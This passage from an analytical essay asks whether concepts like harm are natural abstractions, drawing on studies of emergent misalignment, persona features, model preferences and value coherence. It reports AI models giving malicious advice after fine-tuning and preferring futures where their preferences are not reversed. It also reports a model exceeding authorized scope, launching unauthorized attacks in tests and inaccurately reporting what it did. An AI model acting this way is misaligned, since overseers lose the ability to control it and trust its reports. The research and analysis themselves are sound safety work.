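However, the researchers chose the six categories and labelled the sentences. A probe with 2,048 weights can separate almost any 2,000 sentences into two groups, even if the groups were assigned at random, so its success counts only on sentences it wasn't trained on. A probe for sentences about cricket would probably pass that test too, so passing it doesn't show that the six categories are natural. Better evidence would be a method that found the same categories without labels, or a demonstration that they predict moral judgments better than a rival list, such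 as Curry and colleagues' seven kinds of cooperation.

### From insecure code to bank robbery

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that language models connected different kinds of bad conduct without being given moral labels. They fine-tuned the models, which means training them further, on a small set of 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The models then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect called emergent misalignment.

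How often this happened depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites rates of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team selected and 6% on 48 that the team had preregistered. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in a coding model from the Qwen family. It didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the requests presented the insecure code as educational. The effect therefore depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as its flaws.

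Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad advice about health, law, money, car maintenance and other subjects. After GPT-4o had learned to give wrong advice about cars, it answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect also appeared in models that had never had safety training. Misalignment still spread when the team gave a model no examples of bad answers and only rewarded it for incorrect ones, although a reward is just a number and contains far less information than a written answer. The team suggests that this kind of misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

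We would expect these results if "bad conduct" were a natural latent over human writing. An observer who reads only a programmer's sabotaged code can reasonably guess what the same programmer would say about money. But the guess could depend on a concept of bad conduct or on a concept of a bad character. These differ because a bad character can have traits that aren't wrong, such as a film villain's sarcasm and fondness for dramatic speeches.

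### A villain learned from stories

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many separate features, to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after training on bad answers. They then strengthened or weakened these one at a time and kept the ten that most reliably produced misaligned answers in the original model and suppressed such answers in the misaligned models.

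The most powerful of the ten features was one they call the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. When the team strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character. Several of the other features concern sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice and sarcastic fan fiction. Some of the models that write out their reasoning before answering also mentioned an alternative character, such as a "bad boy persona".

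Strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase its factual errors, whereas strengthening a satire feature did increase them. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. We would expect these differences if the models had learned several disreputable characters rather than a single concept of bad conduct.

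The effect was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of the misalignment, and a similar number of good answers about health worked nearly as well. It seems unlikely that so few examples could create or erase a model's concept of bad conduct. They could more easily switch the model between characters it had already learned.

The persona may still partly reflect how real people behave. People who sell fake medicine may well be more likely to cheat in other ways, so a concept of an untrustworthy person could be useful to any mind that deals with people. The comic villain, however, is a convention of human storytelling. To test whether a model has learned a concept of harm or one of villainy, researchers could fine-tune it on harmful advice from a kind and sincere speaker who is mistaken. If the model learned a concept of harm, it should give more harmful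 answers elsewhere without becoming malicious.

### Looking for one direction across models

The case for a single concept would be stronger if models trained on different kinds of bad data all changed in the same direction. Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that the directions were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

Nadaf looked for a shared structure in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once as careful. Because the answer didn't change, any difference in the model's activity had to come from the description. The differences for four unrelated subjects, including code, overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions. Most of the shared part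 was distinct from writing style.

Nadaf then removed this part of the model's activity throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the shared part to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

The experiment has important limits. The removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on, so the model may have had nothing to generalize from. The model had already been trained as an assistant, so it is unclear whether the structure came from pretraining. Its answers also did not reproduce the original contrast. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for versions trained on the educational framing. The expected difference appeared only in a finer measurement of how the first step of training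 would shift the odds of bad answers.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute that a general direction exists. They fine-tuned models on several datasets, some of which they rewrote in another format without changing the content. For example, they turned questions and answers about health into requests for computer code that encoded the same bad advice. One dataset contained only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and no harmful advice.

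| Model family | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

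These figures are hard to explain if the direction represents harm. Liking bad recorder music harms nobody, yet training a model on that preference moved it in nearly the same direction as training it on dangerous medical advice. Training on the same medical advice written as code moved it in a noticeably different direction. When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model, the medical model became more misaligned.

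Li and colleagues could also use the original model's representations to predict where misalignment would spread. Prompts that the original model represented as more similar to the training data tended to produce more evil answers after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evilness of the answers was −0.73. Another language model scored the answers, and its scores correlated with human scores at only about 0.6. Instructing a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch the model to an evil persona.

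Both sets of results could be right, because the studies measured different things. Nadaf varied what the model was told about a speaker, while Li and colleagues compared what different kinds of training had changed. A model could have one representation of a reckless speaker that fine-tuning uses heavily when the data looks like conversation and much less when it looks like code. That would be good evidence that human writing contains a recognizable type of bad adviser, but the case for a general concept of bad conduct would still be weak, even within language models.

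### Preferences that are coherent until the question changes

Other researchers have asked whether models have values of their own. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then tried to assign each outcome a utility that would predict the choices. These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, where the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

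Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. More capable models also had more similar utilities. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts convergence like this, but Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models became similar because they learned from overlapping text.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the result about human lives depended on how they asked the question. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral option, it chose "no preference" for every pair of the 11 countries. They also gave five models survey questions, changing only the order of the answer options or whether the model had to reply with a number or words. These changes often shifted the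 models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally, since its developers may have trained it to give the acceptable answer whenever one is available. Its forced choices don't prove that it values some lives more, either. A person who must choose between two identical cups might always take the left one without valuing it more. As with Lichtenstein and Slovic's students, a ranking that fits one kind of question may not be recoverable from another, in which case it fails the redundancy condition.

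Work in 2026 has supported some of the original findings and limited what can be concluded from them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out. More capable models again had stronger and more consistent preferences. The models also largely agreed about which kinds of questions to answer, with a median correlation of 0.79. They liked explaining concepts, and avoided making ethical judgments and answering questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. They agreed less when choosing between professional tasks, though real estate work ranked last overall. This dislike of real estate probably doesn't extend to minds in general, so agreement about moral outcomes among the same sort of models should be interpreted with similar caution.

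In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether language models' preferences extend sensibly to new cases. For example, someone who would choose a medicine that eases a disease over a new museum should also choose a medicine that cures the disease over the museum. Ajayi and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives. For each pairing of an outcome with an alternative, a model passed if it never chose a better version of the outcome less often than a worse one.

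| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model was not the most coherent, and giving models time to reason helped more than making them larger. The test is strict because a single small dip counts as a failure. If each of the six steps between versions had an independent 5% chance of a dip, about 26% of the comparisons would fail, which is close to the best result in the table. Still, Ajayi and colleagues have good reason to doubt that a utility function fitted to one list of outcomes describes values that a model would apply to other outcomes.

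In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether these preferences affect anything else a model does. They fitted rankings that predicted 94.4% of seven models' new choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Judges who didn't know the outcomes preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the models were told to make an effort, judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time.

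Models did worse work when winning would fund something harmful. Judges preferred it to the same model's work with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. Whether an outcome was harmful therefore affected the models' work more than their own rankings did. But Zhou and Ackerman picked outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this effect may come from that training.

### From having a concept to acting on it

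An agent can know what people value without caring about it. Carlsmith accepts this, but in an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he argues that pretraining makes caring more likely. A model that learns from human text must understand "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty" before developers train it to behave in particular ways. Natural selection couldn't make our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. Developers, by contrast, can reward behaviour that fits a concept the model already has, and the concept may then become part of what motivates the model.

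*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives some evidence that pretraining text affects a model's later behaviour. It compares models trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with and without text that discusses AI. Removing that text made misaligned behaviour less common, except on questions drawn from textbooks, where both models were misaligned 40% of the time. Adding artificial examples of AI systems behaving well had a much larger effect, though they were only about 1% of the training text.

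Carlsmith's argument also applies to bad motives, because pretraining teaches a model what a villain is. Emergent misalignment shows that a little further training can lead the model to use that concept. He also acknowledges that researchers who look inside models are more likely to notice representations that people can understand, so their findings may make models seem more human than they are. He thinks models may well have quite alien motives. This worries him less than it worries Yudkowsky and Soares because he wants AI systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, not systems whose goals would be safe to pursue without limit. Similarly, an image classifier can be reliable enough for practical use even if it makes some mistakes that no human would.

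There is less evidence about corrigibility. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models assigned lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. That result concerns only stated choices, and Hudson's coding test showed only that models can follow a written description of a corrigible goal. Neither shows whether a model has a single internal representation of corrigibility.

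### What a failure to stay in scope can show

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates the difficulty in practice. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 for long tasks with little supervision, but shelved it in late September. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and inaccurately reported what it had done. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems described a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorized limits.

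Several explanations fit this behaviour. The model may not have understood which actions its users had authorized. It may have understood but continued because its training had rewarded finishing the task. Or the instructions may have been unclear enough that two careful people would have disagreed about what they allowed. The failure shows that training a model to complete harder tasks doesn't guarantee that it will stay within its limits. It doesn't show that "authorized" is an unnatural concept, because a model can understand a limit and still exceed it.

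Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra provide better evidence about understanding. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the model carried out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs. In some runs, it reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. In those runs, the model could apparently apply the concept of scope but didn't treat it as decisive.

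Even this evidence is uncertain. A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its action, and the institute noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognized the simulation. OpenAI's usual safeguards were also switched off. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI still planned to investigate why the later model had become worse at staying in scope. One model's regression with an unknown cause is therefore weak evidence that capable systems generally will resist limits.

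Researchers could test a model's understanding and motives separately. Suppose they describe 100 unauthorized actions to a model and ask which ones its instructions allow, then give it opportunities to take the same actions during real tasks. If it correctly identifies 95 as unauthorized but takes 30 of the actions, most of the problem must lie in its motives. If it identifies only 60, poor understanding could explain much of its behavior. The researchers would first have to check that people agree the 100 actions are unauthorized.

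### Learners with little human moral language

A better test of whether moral concepts are natural would use learners that had seen little or no human moral language. *Alignment Pretraining* shows that researchers can remove one subject from a model's training text and compare the results. Morality would be much harder to remove. Even if someone deleted every use of "wrong" and "cruel", a model could still learn a great deal about theft from a story in which villagers stop speaking to a thief. Researchers could train a series of models, removing first the moral words, then accounts of praise, blame and punishment, and finally most descriptions of how people treat one another. If every model in the series still had a direction for "harmful", the moral vocabulary would be a less likely explanation for it.

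Other learners could be trained without any human text. They might live in simulated worlds where they gather food, trade, injure one another and communicate with signals they invent. Their senses, bodies and goals should differ, and cheating should benefit the cheater in some worlds and not in others. The designers must not reward fairness or punish harm directly, because that would build the answer into the experiment.

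Each learner would have to predict what the others did. The researchers would decide how to divide the observations into batches before looking at the results, then check whether any internal variable met the conditions of mediation and redundancy. They would match variables across learners by what the variables predicted, without using moral labels. After that, they would compare the shared variable with human judgments about harm. They would concentrate on cases that separate harm from similar concepts, such as a painful operation that saves the patient, a broken rule that hurts nobody, or an injury that the victim never discovers.

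The experiment also needs concepts for which the researchers already know what result to expect. Most of the learners should form a concept of an obstacle, and none should form the concept of offside. If they disagreed even about obstacles, they would be too limited or too different for their disagreement about harm to be useful evidence. Finding suitable learners is the main practical difficulty, because Wentworth's standard requires fairly general abilities, and the systems that come closest to having them have learned mostly from human text.

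A positive result from such learners would be much more informative than one from an ordinary language model. Suppose the learners have a 60% chance of converging on "harmful" if the concept is natural and a 10% chance if it is specific to humans. The observer who began with even odds would then raise the probability that the concept is natural to 86% if the learners converged, and lower it to 31% if they did not.

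If the learners fail to form a concept of harm, the concept might still be a natural abstraction. When injuries in the simulated world heal at once and never affect what anyone does next, a concept of harm summarizes very little, and the learners may lack it just as people who have never encountered snow may lack a concept of snow. The researchers would also have to measure separately whether learners with the concept avoid causing harm.
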